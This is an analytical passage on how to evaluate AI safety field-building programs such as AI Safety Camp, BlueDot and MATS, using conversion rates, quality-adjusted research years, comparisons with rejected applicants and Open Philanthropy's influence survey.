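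BlueDot's results are still fairly close to those for AI Safety Camp. Counting everyone who might be a convert gives 31% for BlueDot and 21% for the camp, and the stricter tests give 6% and 8%. The programs are reasonably comparable because both were cheap and open to most applicants. Leech recalled that the camp accepted about 80% of applicants in 2018, and BlueDot made offers to 76% in 2022. The two strict tests also have different weaknesses, since one is based on experience and the other on plans. A conversion rate below 10% is therefore a sensible guess for programs of this kind, though neither evaluation had a comparison group to check it against.

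### Counting the people who entered sooner

A conversion rate does not measure the benefit to the 85 people whom BlueDot says it helped along. Similarly, 8 of 24 respondents to an AI Safety Camp survey said the camp had nudged them in a direction they were already going. In a later funding appeal, AI Safety Camp quotes an alumnus, Ariel Gil, who guesses that without the camp he would have started working full-time in the field at least a year later.

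One can put conversion and acceleration on the same scale by counting years of work:

years added = (converts × length of career) + (people accelerated × years saved)

If a career in AI safety lasts 10 years, and BlueDot brought each of the other 85 into the field six months early, the course added 200 years of work through its 20 converts and 42.5 through the other 85, at about £620 per added year. Acceleration accounts for 18% of the total. If only the next three years matter, because after that it will be too late to influence how advanced AI turns out, the converts add 60 years and acceleration still adds 42.5, which is 41% of the total. An evaluator who expects advanced AI soon should therefore care much less about whether a program converts people or only speeds them up.

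No program has measured the time saved. Alumni can only guess at it, and those who liked a program are likely to overestimate it.

### Why costs at different career stages do not compare

Holton and Yagudin found no figures on how many people became researchers because of programs like MATS, so they used the LTFF's grants database as a benchmark. Its "upskilling" grants, which support people while they learn to do research, averaged $53,000 a year. The camp's headline cost per new researcher was lower, even assuming that every upskilling grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field.

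Part of the camp's advantage comes from unpaid work, since its cheapest version pays participants nothing. If 100 people each put in 10 hours a week for 12 weeks, they give 12,000 hours, or about six full-time years. At $53,000 a year, that time is worth $318,000, about five times the camp's $60,000 budget. A donor can reasonably ignore this cost because the volunteers choose to bear it, but an upskilling grant does pay for the person's time.

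A more basic problem with the comparison is that many people need both a camp and a grant. Suppose a $60,000 camp takes 100 newcomers, ten of them go on to a year's upskilling grant, and eight of those become researchers. The camp can report a cost of $7,500 per researcher and the fund $66,250, but the combined cost was $73,750, and neither could have produced the eight without the other. In a comment on the assessment, one alumnus said he got his start through the camp, took BlueDot's course in parallel, attended two MATS programs and then lived on a research grant.

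Ryan Kidd of MATS made this objection in the discussion of the assessment, calling it a false equivalence to compare $40,000 for a new researcher with $80,000 for a year of an existing researcher's work, because a funder can't have the second without the first. He thought training and mentorship, more than money, limited how fast the field could grow. He suggested judging each program by how well it does its own part, and giving the most money to whichever stage is the bottleneck. Holton accepted that the programs are "complements rather than substitutes", which means a funder can't choose between them by comparing their costs per researcher.

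Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organizers, agreed that the camp and MATS do different jobs but disagreed that they are successive stages. Some people attend the camp more than once, and one who had led a project returned the next year as a participant in someone else's. Established academics join part-time while keeping their jobs. If careers are this irregular, an evaluator cannot calculate a researcher's full cost by adding up a standard series of programs, and would have to trace what each person received.

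Bringing a researcher into the field also costs little compared with employing them afterwards. If a donor spends $12,000 to bring in a researcher and then $80,000 a year for five years of their work, the camp accounts for 3% of the $412,000 total. Holton and Yagudin point out that the donor gets a much better deal if a company, university or government pays the salary. But when philanthropists pay for both, the quality of the research matters much more than whether entry cost $6,000 or $30,000.

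### The dispute over the assessment

The organizers paid Arb $10,000, a large sum for a camp that might run on $60,000 a year. According to a note added to the assessment, both of Arb's directors, Yagudin and Leech, were alumni of the camp and had friends in its community. Holton had no such ties and investigated independently, but the two directors and the camp's organizers could comment on a draft. Leech also appears in the results as a typical example of the researchers who called the camp pivotal. Without his reply, the survey rate would fall from 16.7% to 13%.

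A commenter on the camp's fundraising post doubted that people can publicly criticize whoever is paying them, unless they have a long record of doing so. Linsefors answered that she and her co-organizer had asked for an honest evaluation and were unlikely to hire Arb again whatever it found. The commenter replied that being paid makes people feel indebted even when they expect no more money.

Some bias is likely, but it probably weakened the assessment less than the lack of a comparison group did. Holton and Yagudin preferred the second lowest of their four rates, but they published all four, so readers who distrust their judgment can recalculate with another. The assessment is more one-sided in its assumptions that more safety research is good and that the camp did no harm to its participants or to the field.

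Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, made the main case against the assessment in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. He argued that impact is heavy-tailed, so an evaluator should add up the value of alumni's research instead of counting researchers. Among the papers the camp listed as its own, he also found only two from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a conference workshop. That seemed poor to him for a program whose last edition had 52 participants.

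Linsefors replied that the list covered only work done at the camp, whose main purpose was to help people learn. Alumni, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, had published far more afterwards. She agreed that counting alumni's later research was a good idea, but said it would take a lot more work. Kwa later updated his comment to point to her reply.

She has the better argument about the papers, since newcomers on a part-time project rarely produce publishable work. Kwa's point about the heavy tail is harder to answer. Holton and Yagudin named a typical and an outstanding researcher among the eight converts they tracked: Fabien Roger, then at Redwood Research, and Alex Mallen, then at EleutherAI. Suppose seven of the eight are worth 1 unit each and the best is worth 50, which makes 57 in total. If the best one would have entered the field anyway, the camp's contribution falls to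 7. That one uncertain judgment changes the result about eightfold, while raising the conversion rate from 5% to 10% would only double it.

### Adjusting for quality

The Center for AI Safety commissioned a set of models that try to put a number on quality. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done today by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning who is at peak productivity. The scientist must also work on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to protect AI models from inputs designed to fool them. The modelers convert other people's work into this unit by multiplying:

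QARYs per participant = role × ability × sum over the career of (time worked × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

Professors are weighted at 10, research scientists at 1, and engineers and PhD students at 0.1. A program's benefit is the expected weighted total with the program minus the expected weighted total without it.

| Program | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
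| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Safety workshop at a machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

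By these figures, the social was about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship, and each year of good research it produced cost $35. If that were true, funders should spend almost all their money on such events until the events stopped working. The modelers probably overestimated how much an evening's conversation changes what people work on.

The modelers acknowledged that their inputs were rough. For the student programs, they chose most of the assumptions after a moment's thought, then adjusted them to be consistent. The estimate for undergraduate stipends changed greatly with each set of guesses. Using only the cost and the number of participants, it was 560 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) per $1 million. It rose to 2,600 when the modelers added the chance of becoming a researcher and weights for different roles, and to 18,000 when they added ability and relevance.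 It fell to 340 after they accounted for productivity, people leaving AI, and time.

Time has such a large effect because the models discount research by 20% for each year of delay. The reasoning is that new research topics grow quickly, so people who arrive early have more influence on them. At that rate, a year of research today is worth as much as six years of research done eight years from now, when an undergraduate might be finishing a PhD. Others believe that safety research will become more useful once researchers can study more advanced AI systems. If its value rises by 20% a year, a year of research today is worth 0.23 of a year done eight years from now. The two views therefore differ by a factor of 26 on how much that student's research is worth relative to research done today.

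Holton applied the unit to AI Safety Camp, assuming that each new researcher would do ten QARYs of work and cost $30,000, or 333 QARYs per $1 million. Joel Becker pointed out that he had left out the 20% discount and the low weight for engineers. Holton then counted only half the alumni and gave each 4.5 years, which lowered the estimate to about 75. He added that a three-year delay before new researchers start contributing would halve that. With the delay included, the estimate had fallen almost ninefold within a day, though no one had new information about the camp.

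These models are more useful for finding why two people disagree than for ranking programs. A funder and an organizer can each enter their own discount rate and see whether they still disagree. But QARYs assign no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, so they are a poor measure of programs that lead to careers in policy.

### Checking the claims against the size of the field

Evaluators can check programs' claims against the growth in the number of people in the field, without knowing what anyone would otherwise have done. If programs together claim to have added more people than the field gained, some of the claims must be too high.

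*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted 1,100 workers, about 600 of them technical. That is 700 more than the 2022 count, but part of the increase comes from organizations that the earlier count missed. The growth rates in the new data, 21% a year for technical work and about 30% for the rest, imply that the field had about 570 people in 2022 and gained only about 530. However, the 2025 count leaves out many people who work on safety outside the listed organizations. One reader noticed that the figures for past years keep being revised upward, and inferred that the true number was 50–100% higher. An interview with Dewi Erwan, who leads work at BlueDot Impact, put the number of people working full-time to make AI go well at two to three thousand. This figure, which BlueDot published in October 2026, is a round guess but the most recent available.

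Measured from 400 in 2022, the field has then gained 1,600 to 2,600 people. On its website, BlueDot Impact reports more than 10,000 alumni. A donor who applied its 25% figure for "impactful roles" to all of them, and added other programs' published results, would get this:

| Program | Calculation | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BlueDot | 25% of 10,000 alumni | 2,500 |
| MATS | 75% of 631 participants | 470 |
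| Kairos | Its own count | 80 |
| AI Safety Camp | 5–10% of 249 participants | 12–25 |
| Total | | About 3,070 |

Four programs would then account for more people than the whole field gained, and slightly more than it contains at the top of Erwan's range. The number who entered is larger than the gain, because some entrants replaced people who left. If a tenth of the field left each year, about 580 more people entered over the four years, bringing the total to between 2,200 and 3,200. Even if 3,200 people entered, these four programs would have to be responsible for nearly all of them.

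The likely explanation is that the published results do not measure how many people each program added to the field. Only the camp tried to exclude from its figure those who would have entered anyway. Some of BlueDot's graduates already worked in the field when they enrolled, and the 25% may not apply to all 10,000 alumni. Some people also appear under more than one program. If BlueDot had instead converted 6% of its alumni, as the strict count for 2022 suggests, it would have added about 600 people. That would be between a quarter and two fifths of the field's gain, which is high but possible.

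Christopher Clay's estimate that 80% of fellowship alumni still work in AI safety has the same problem. If his 647 profiles covered a third to a half of all alumni, as he thought, 80% would be 1,000 to 1,600 people. But the 2025 headcount for the whole field was 1,100, including everyone who joined before these fellowships existed. Either the headcount is much too low or the 80% is too high, and probably both.

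The number of jobs in the field depends largely on how much funders and AI companies are willing to spend. If employers would have filled every post anyway, the programs have added nobody, even if the total they claim to have added is smaller than the field's growth. The programs may still have improved the choice of candidates. For a stricter check on that total, programs could give a trusted outsider the names of the people they claim to have added and the share of credit they claim for each. The outsider could then remove duplicates and find anyone whose shares add up to more than 100%.

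## Comparing participants with rejected applicants

The conversion rates for AI Safety Camp and BlueDot's course depend on guesses about what alumni would otherwise have done. Evaluators can replace those guesses with data on similar applicants whom the program rejected. If 60% of a program's fellows work in AI safety eighteen months after applying, compared with 40% of similar rejected applicants, then the program raised the rate by 20 percentage points, and two thirds of its placements would have happened anyway.

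The hard part is finding rejected applicants who are similar enough to the people a program admitted.

### Lotteries, cutoffs and matching

In a lottery, program staff identify applicants they would be equally happy to admit, then draw names to fill the places. Because chance alone decides who wins, winners and losers should on average be equally skilled, driven and well connected, and similar even in ways nobody recorded. To keep the comparison fair, evaluators must count everyone in the group the draw put them in. Some winners turn down their place because they have found something better, so leaving them out would make the program look worse than it is. If 90% of winners attend, and the winners' placement rate is 18 percentage points higher than the losers', the effect on those who attended is 18 ÷ 0.9, or 20 points.

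A cutoff comparison, or regression discontinuity design, compares applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff, so it doesn't need a lottery. If a fellowship admits everyone who scores at least 70, an evaluator can compare people who scored 70 or 71 with people who scored 68 or 69. This assumes that the two groups differ only in whether they got in. The assumption fails if staff move promising applicants above the cutoff, because the admitted group will then have strengths that the scores don't show. Thomas-Walters, who proposed this design in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, notes that it measures the effect only on borderline applicants. The result can help a funder decide whether a program should admit 70 people instead of 60, but not whether the program should exist.

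Matching compares participants with rejected applicants whose records look the same. It works with old records and any admissions process, but it assumes that those records contain everything that affected both admission and later careers. If interviewers noticed that an applicant was unusually determined and didn't write it down, her match will probably be less determined, and the comparison will count the effect of her extra determination as an effect of the program.

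Hidden differences between participants and non-participants can make a program look effective when it isn't. Azzam, Bates and Fairris (2022) evaluated a program meant to keep first-year students from leaving a public research university. In a lottery among students who agreed to take part, they detected no effect. When they compared participants with other students without using the lottery, they found a large, statistically significant benefit. The students who agreed to the lottery may have been unusual, which could explain some of the gap between the two results.

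With any of the three designs, rejected applicants may join another program. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* describes applying to every open fellowship and getting several rejections before being accepted by MATS. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* urges programs to refer rejected applicants to other opportunities, which helps the applicants but makes evaluation harder. If 30% of the rejected group join an equally good program, the group's placement rate rises from 40% to 46%, and the measured effect falls from 20 points to 14. The smaller figure is right for a donor who wants to know what this program adds to the others, but too low for a donor deciding whether to fund such programs at all.

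### Doctors at the National Institutes of Health

Evaluators can learn a lot from old application records, as a study of American doctors shows. From 1953, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) brought young doctors to its campus for two or three years of research under experienced scientists. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) followed 3,075 men who applied between 1965 and 1975, passed a first screen on paper and had an interview at the NIH. Of these, 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not.

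The Vietnam War made the rejected applicants a better comparison group than usual. Time at the NIH counted as military service, which led many doctors with little interest in research to apply. About a fifth of eligible men applied in 1963, and by some accounts nearly four fifths did in 1971. In 2015, an archivist found the rejected applicants' index cards, which people had assumed were destroyed. The researchers traced careers by hand through medical licenses, CVs and web searches, and lost track of only 13 people.

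The researchers estimated each man's chance of attending from his publications, medical school, intended hospital and other records, then weighted the data to make the two groups alike. For example, a man with an 80% chance of attending counts 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times if he attended and 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 times if he did not. They also adjusted for the chance of leaving research, since a full-time clinician has little opportunity to publish.

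| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend | Raw difference | After weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First job after training in research | 69% | 46% | 23 points | 17 points |
| First job after training in academia | 76% | 57% | 19 points | 11 points |
| Career publications | 77.8 | 37.3 | 109% more | 64% more |
| Joined the research elite | 7.7% | 2.2% | 3.7 times the odds | 1.8 times the odds |

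"Elite" here means winning a Nobel Prize or one of a few other high honors. Azoulay and colleagues describe attendees as twice as likely to choose research, but that figure is an odds ratio. The increase in probability is about a third.

The weighting can't correct for anything the interviewers saw that isn't in the records. The NIH said it chose people partly for their interest in research, and most of the application files are gone. Attendees had applied to 3.9 NIH institutes on average, against 2.9 for the others, so they may have been more interested. No record of offers survives, so some non-attendees may have turned down a place. But people who ran the selection remembered very close decisions. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he got in because he had studied literature and his interviewer's wife, a poet, had often complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked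 about books.

For research jobs, adjusting for all recorded differences removed 6 of the 23 points. Unrecorded differences would have to matter almost three times as much to remove the other 17, which seems unlikely, though they could easily account for some of those points. Many of the men who did not attend also trained in research elsewhere, so the study mostly compares the NIH with the next best option. The study is good evidence that early research training can change careers, but a three-month fellowship might do much less than two years at the NIH.

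### The nearest cases in and around AI safety

No AI safety program, including the 17 that Thomas-Walters audited, appears to have published a follow-up of its rejected applicants or the results of a lottery. In response to the audit, ML4Good said it would aim to publish a comparison group for its next cohort.

The closest case is Future Academy, a free six-month program on choosing a high-impact career that covered AI among other topics. It received about 400 applications in 2022. For Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective*, the organizers surveyed the top 30 applicants they had rejected, leaving out people already deeply involved in effective altruism. They offered a $20 gift card, and 14 people replied. Ten of them had done nothing similar instead.

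The organizers scored everyone's expected career contribution. A 10, the highest score they gave, meant roughly that the person had a junior job in an important field and showed real promise in it.

| | Fellows | Rejected applicants who replied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People scored | 25 | 14 |
| Scored 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Scored 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Scored 1 or 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Average score | 3.2 | 2.1 |

Impact Academy reported that the rejected group scored about 40% lower than the fellows, but the correct figure is 34%. The organizers scaled the rejected group's 14 replies up to 21 people, although the fellows' total covers 25, and they seem to have entered five people with a score of 2 where scaling gives three. Both percentages depend heavily on individual respondents. Changing one of the 14 scores from 1 to 10 would reduce the 34% gap to 14%, and changing one from 10 to 1 would increase it to 55%.

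The scoring was also uneven, because the organizers knew the fellows well but judged the rejected applicants from survey answers and looked up only four of them on LinkedIn. They called themselves "obviously biased" and wanted outsiders to do this work in future. The difference was smaller in the two groups' own accounts, with 92% of fellows and 71% of the rejected applicants saying they had changed their careers for the better. So the evaluation is very weak evidence that the program worked, but it does show that a small organization can get nearly half of its rejected applicants to answer a survey for a few hundred dollars.

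Non-Trivial, which runs research programs for high school students, surveyed former fellows and finalists who had not become fellows, and compared their test scores and university places. The response rate was 36%. Of those admitted to a university, 43% of the 2024 fellows and 20% of the finalists got into a top one. But Non-Trivial selects fellows for academic ability, so selection could explain the whole difference. The finalists had also completed a shorter program.

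The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills and has long had ties to AI safety, randomized some admissions in 2012 and surveyed people a year later. It didn't publish the results because the study was too small to be informative. Its staff later called the decision not to publish a mistake.

### How well application scores predict performance

MATS has much better records than any of these programs. About 2,200 people applied for its tenth cohort, in summer 2026. About 600 reached the last stage based on their scores. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted, and about 120 received offers. Whether those who narrowly missed out make a good comparison group depends on how well the selection process identifies promising people.

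MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared the applications of fellows in three earlier cohorts with the ratings their mentors later gave them.

| Cohort | Fellows | Variation in ratings explained by applications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 57 | 8% |
| 8 | 67 | 34% |
| 9 | 55 | 26% |

The accompanying text puts all three figures under 25%, which contradicts the table. But the table's figures are too high, because with so few fellows any set of features will fit the ratings partly by chance. MATS used roughly three to five features for cohort 7 and seven to nine for cohorts 8 and 9. The same number of random features would have explained, on average, 5–9% of the variation in ratings in cohort 7 and 11–17% in cohorts 8 and 9. After a standard correction for this, the applications explain almost none of the variation in cohort 7, about a quarter in cohort 8 and about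 an eighth in cohort 9.

Selection could still be useful despite these results, because only admitted applicants have ratings, a problem statisticians call range restriction. Suppose an application score explains 25% of the variation in performance among all applicants, and a program admits the top 5%. The admitted applicants all have similar scores, so the score explains only about 4% of the variation in performance among them. As a group, they would still perform far better than the average applicant.

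MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* shows the same pattern. It compares pairs of applicants, one whom at least one mentor's team ranked and one whom none did. The ranked applicant had the higher score in 82% of pairs across the whole pool but only 68% in the last stage, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Among 87 applicants who took a separate work test designed by Anthropic, the score had almost no correlation (0.05) with their result on that test.

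Yale's effective altruism group similarly found little relationship between applicants' interview scores for a student discussion fellowship and how involved they became after being admitted. Interviewers scored applicants from 1 to 5 on six qualities and admitted about 15 people a term. McCurdy and Woodside later ranked the fellows by involvement, from dropping out to becoming the group's president. Across four cohorts, the correlations between interview scores and involvement were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. McCurdy and Woodside argued that if the scores couldn't predict which fellows would become more involved, they had no evidence that the last person admitted was better than the first one rejected. They stopped turning away applicants who met a basic standard, as long as they had room.

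One reader objected that height hardly predicts pay among professional basketball players, yet teams are right to choose tall ones. This is range restriction again, and it matters most for the summer 2020 cohort, for which the group interviewed 40 people. It matters less for the two spring cohorts, for which the group admitted most of the 22 people it interviewed. The samples were also very small. With 15 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could have missed some value in the scores. The conclusion about the borderline applicants still seems right, because a score that separates strong applicants from weak ones can be close to useless for choosing between those ranked 15th and 16th.

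If admission near the cutoff is close to chance, evaluators can use the people who just missed out as a fair comparison group, almost as if the program had held a lottery. It would also mean that selectors can't reliably tell applicants near the cutoff apart.

### What MATS could do with its records

The score that decides who reaches the last stage would not work as a cutoff for this comparison. Mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who advanced on their scores, so scoring just above the line gave applicants almost no chance of a place. Others advanced by special routes. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes one group that scored below the line but advanced through a separate process run by the researcher Neel Nanda. Mentors ranked 57% of that group.

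The comparison that matters is between the applicants on each mentor's list who got offers and those who were waitlisted. According to the figures in MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 188 applicants. About 120 got offers, leaving roughly 68 whom a mentor wanted but who did not get one. MATS could look up all 188 after eighteen months and compare the two groups. The offer group should include everyone who received an offer, not only the 108 who accepted, a figure reported in MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*.

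Even this comparison would favor MATS somewhat, because mentors ranked the people they liked best at the top. Suppose the 120 were the top scorers among 2,200 applicants, the 68 came next, and half of the 68 later worked in the field. If scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later success, about 62% of the 120 would have worked in the field without any program, so a fellowship with no effect would appear to raise the rate by 12 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.2, the false effect would be 4 points. MATS could reduce this bias further by comparing only the last person to get an offer on each list with the first who didn't, or by matching on application data.

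Some rejected applicants also apply again. About 26% of applicants to the tenth cohort had applied before, as had 86 of the 188 whom mentors ranked. Some people who narrowly miss one cohort will therefore be fellows in the next. They should stay in the rejected group for the analysis, but the comparison then partly measures how much sooner MATS got people into the field. Kidd says that getting people into the field sooner is MATS's main goal, so the date of each person's first job in the field would be a better outcome than whether they had one by a fixed date.

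Applicants gave MATS their data for a different purpose, so MATS would need either their consent or a documented legal basis to use it for this comparison. Thomas-Walters suggests adding a consent checkbox to future application forms. She also recommends publishing the definition of success before anyone sees the results, and having someone code the outcomes without knowing which applicants were accepted.

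### How many people a comparison needs

The number of people needed depends mainly on how large an effect the evaluator wants to detect. For two groups of equal size with placement rates p₁ and p₂:

people per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Rate without the program | Rate with the program | People per group |
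| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 60% | 94 |
| 46% | 60% | 195 |
| 50% | 60% | 384 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |

The second row is the earlier case, in which 30% of the rejected group join another program. This doubles the number of people needed. All these figures are for a yes-or-no outcome, and measuring the value of each person's research would take far more people.

Most programs are too small to make this comparison alone. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA takes 30. With 30 people in each group, an evaluator would miss a rise from 40% to 60% about two times in three, and a careless reader might conclude that the program didn't work. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests combining data from several programs, although this gives one average effect for all of them.

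MATS is large enough to make this comparison on its own. With 120 people offered places and 68 on the waitlist, data from one cohort would be enough to detect an effect of about 21 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take five cohorts. MATS has already run ten, though the early ones were smaller and it may not have kept every mentor's list.

An admissions lottery would remove the doubts about selection, but Kidd argued against one in the discussion of the audit. MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and he thought the best mentors would not accept people they hadn't picked. He also expects human-level AI within a few years, so he was reluctant to weaken a cohort for results that might take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters replied that studying past cohorts avoids both problems.

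His objections to drawing lots for every place are strong, but they are weaker against a lottery for only the last place on a mentor's list. Mentors could still choose their favorites, and MATS would toss a coin only when a mentor could not decide between two people. If 50 mentors per cohort agreed to this, two cohorts would supply 100 winners and 100 losers, enough to detect a rise from 40% to 60%. Mentors would lose little if MATS is right that ranking applicants within the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

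## Asking people in the field what influenced them

A funder can compare a program with other influences, such as a book, a student group or a persuasive friend, by asking people who already do useful work what led them to it. A comparison group can show how much one program changed its participants' careers, but not how the program compares with these other influences. Each person surveyed divides the credit among everything that helped, so the same career isn't counted in full for several programs.

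In late 2020, Open Philanthropy asked people who did longtermist work, or were interested in it, what had influenced them. Longtermist work aims to improve the long-run future, mostly by preventing global catastrophes, and AI safety is a large part of it. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the goal as making better-informed grants to support these people and increase their number.

### Whom Open Philanthropy asked

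Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take a survey that probably took about three hours, and paid $200 to each of the 217 who answered. With a 90% response rate, nonresponse bias can't have distorted the results much.

The choice of whom to invite matters far more. Advisers in AI safety, biosecurity and other fields recommended people whose careers they expected to be especially valuable. As a rough test, a person qualified if the adviser would give up a one-time $150,000 donation to the adviser's second-favorite organization to keep that person from being barred from the field. Some of the advisers worked at organizations that the survey asked about.

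Open Philanthropy wanted to survey people who had recently become promising, because it cared most about what was bringing people in at the time. But respondents had first heard of the relevant ideas in 2015 on average, and Rose thinks most of the influences they reported date from 2015 to 2018. MATS started in late 2021, so the survey provides no evidence about it.

Many respondents to the *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) worked on AI or planned to, while others had chosen biosecurity or community-building. The survey divided the AI group into technical work, policy work and a remainder that included forecasting. About 15% of respondents were clearly interested in two or more causes, and many were young and still undecided. The main results combine all respondents, so they describe how people came to longtermist work in general. AI safety researchers may have followed a somewhat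 different path.

Advisers also gave each respondent a weight, their best guess at how much good that person's career would do. Two people with a weight of 50 counted as much as one with a weight of 100. Most weights were below 100, but a few were much higher. One adviser assigned weights to all 217 people, others gave their own figures where they disagreed, and Open Philanthropy averaged the results. People who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights because they'd had more time to do something impressive. Six people who worked at Open Philanthropy or closely with it all got the same weight, so the advisers didn't have to rank them.

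### Four ways of counting influence

The survey began with open questions. Respondents listed anything since their early teens that had raised their expected impact above that of people with similar abilities and backgrounds, then picked the four factors that had mattered most. After these questions, the survey showed them a list of 34 organizations, works and discussion platforms connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They rated each item, then named the three that had helped them most.

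Open Philanthropy calculated four measures from the answers, each with and without the weights.

| Measure | What it counts | Did respondents see the list first? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top factors | Share of the 867 factors that respondents picked as most important | No |
| Mentions | Share of respondents who brought the item up in the open questions | No |
| Impact points | Share of all points from the ratings | Yes |
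| Top influences | Share of the picks when respondents chose three items | Yes |

To calculate impact points, Open Philanthropy scored "slightly helped" as 1, "helped" as 3 and "helped a lot" as 10. The matching answers for influences that had hindered someone scored −1, −3 and −10, and a neutral answer scored 0. Respondents could use each of the two extreme answers up to three times. If they ticked more than one answer for an item, Open Philanthropy averaged the scores.

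Suppose Ines, the engineer from the earlier example, filled in a similar form.

| Influence | Ines's answer | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fellowship | Helped a lot | 10 |
| Grant | Helped a lot | 10 |
| Research camp | Helped | 3 |
| A book about AI risk | Slightly helped | 1 |
| An online forum | Both "slightly hindered" and "helped" | (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1 |
| Total | | 25 |

The fellowship gets 40% of Ines's points. If she has a weight of 20, her "helped a lot" adds 200 weighted points to the fellowship's total, as much as a "slightly helped" from someone with a weight of 200.

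Respondents who find many things helpful affect the result more. Someone who gave three items the top answer and rated the other 31 "helped" would give out 123 points, almost five times as many as Ines.

These answers are also weak evidence about counterfactual impact. Ines can truthfully say that the fellowship helped a lot whether her chance of getting the job without it was 10% or 90%. Open Philanthropy asked respondents whether something else would have had a similar effect if a top factor had been missing, but none of the four measures uses their replies.

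### What the respondents credited

The best-performing influences got about 40 times as many impact points as the worst, and none got more than 10% of the total. Rose lists seven that did well on several measures:

- 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice
- the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences
- local and university effective altruism groups
- the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford
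- the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer, who count as three separate influences

OpenAI, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and LessWrong matched these on some measures but did worse on others.

Across the 34 items, organizations received 60–70% of the credit, books and other content 20–30%, and groups and discussion platforms 10–20%. The open questions also let respondents name people they had dealt with directly. With those people included, organizations received roughly 40% of the credit on the top-factor measure, individuals 30%, content 15% and groups 10%. Some individuals received as much credit as whole organizations just for giving advice or introducing people to each other.

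Open Philanthropy picked its respondents largely from its own network, yet only 45–50% of the top factors they credited clearly had to do with effective altruism or related communities. The rest included a supportive family and an open mind, so about half of what they credited was something a field-builder couldn't fund.

### Whether influence is really spread so evenly

Before the survey, Rose and a colleague thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts had more than 100 times the impact of the rest. They concluded that impact was substantially more even than that, though the differences were still fairly large.

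The scores rule out the extreme picture for these 34 items, at least as respondents reported their influence. An equal split would give each item about 3%, so an item just under 10% has a little over three times the average. Even if three items had 10% each, the other 31 would average 2.3%. For three items to have 100 times as many points as each of the others, they would need 91% of the total. Respondents could have produced that result by giving the same three items the top answer and leaving nearly everything else blank, but they reported moderate help from many sources.

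But the point values could hide much larger differences in impact. Suppose 40 people say that one influence "helped a lot", 40 say "helped" and 40 say "slightly helped", for a total of 560 points. A weaker influence with 14 points could have got them from one answer of each kind, or from three people who said "helped" and five who said "slightly helped". The stronger influence has 40 times as many points either way, but in the second case the ratio would be higher if "helped a lot" were worth more than 10.

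| Value of "helped a lot" | Ratio if the weaker influence helped one person a lot | Ratio if it helped nobody a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 40 | 40 |
| 20 points | 40 | 69 |
| 100 points | 40 | 297 |

A value of 20 is reasonable, since in the earlier calculation for BlueDot's course, converting someone to a ten-year career was worth 20 times as much as bringing someone in six months early. Open Philanthropy published the scores without the mix of answers behind them, so outsiders can't tell which column is more accurate.

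The limit of three top answers probably spreads the scores further apart, because without it generous respondents could have given 10 points to a dozen items. It brings scores closer together only for someone with four or more exceptional influences, who has to mark at least one of them down to 3 points.

Open Philanthropy chose the 34 items in advance, mostly because they were already well known, so the list leaves out the least influential projects. A failed podcast or a forgotten workshop would have scored close to zero, and including a few hundred such projects would have made the gap between best and worst far wider. The results are more reliable for the most influential items, because answers to the open questions revealed no important influence missing from the list. The closest to an important omission was the blog Wait But Why, which mattered to only a few people.

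Some items also combine many separate efforts. Respondents rated local and university groups as one item, but they had attended 66 different groups. Rose calculated impact points for each.

| Groups | Share of group points | Share when weighted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ten highest-scoring groups | 63% | 73% |
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

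The top ten groups average 6.3% of the groups' points each, more than nine times the 0.7% average of the other 56. With the weights, the ratio is 15. No item on the main list got more than 10% of all points, so an average group outside the top ten had at most about 0.07% of all points. If the leading organization had 8%, it had more than 100 times as many points as that group. So the hundredfold gap that Open Philanthropy had expected may reappear if one counts each group as a separate effort.

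That comparison is between a professional organization and a handful of students, and the gaps among the groups are not all due to quality. The groups at the four leading universities were older than most. Respondents were also unusually likely to have been near such a group, since 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. But funders decide on grants to individual groups, and at that level influence in the survey is much more concentrated than the headline result suggests.

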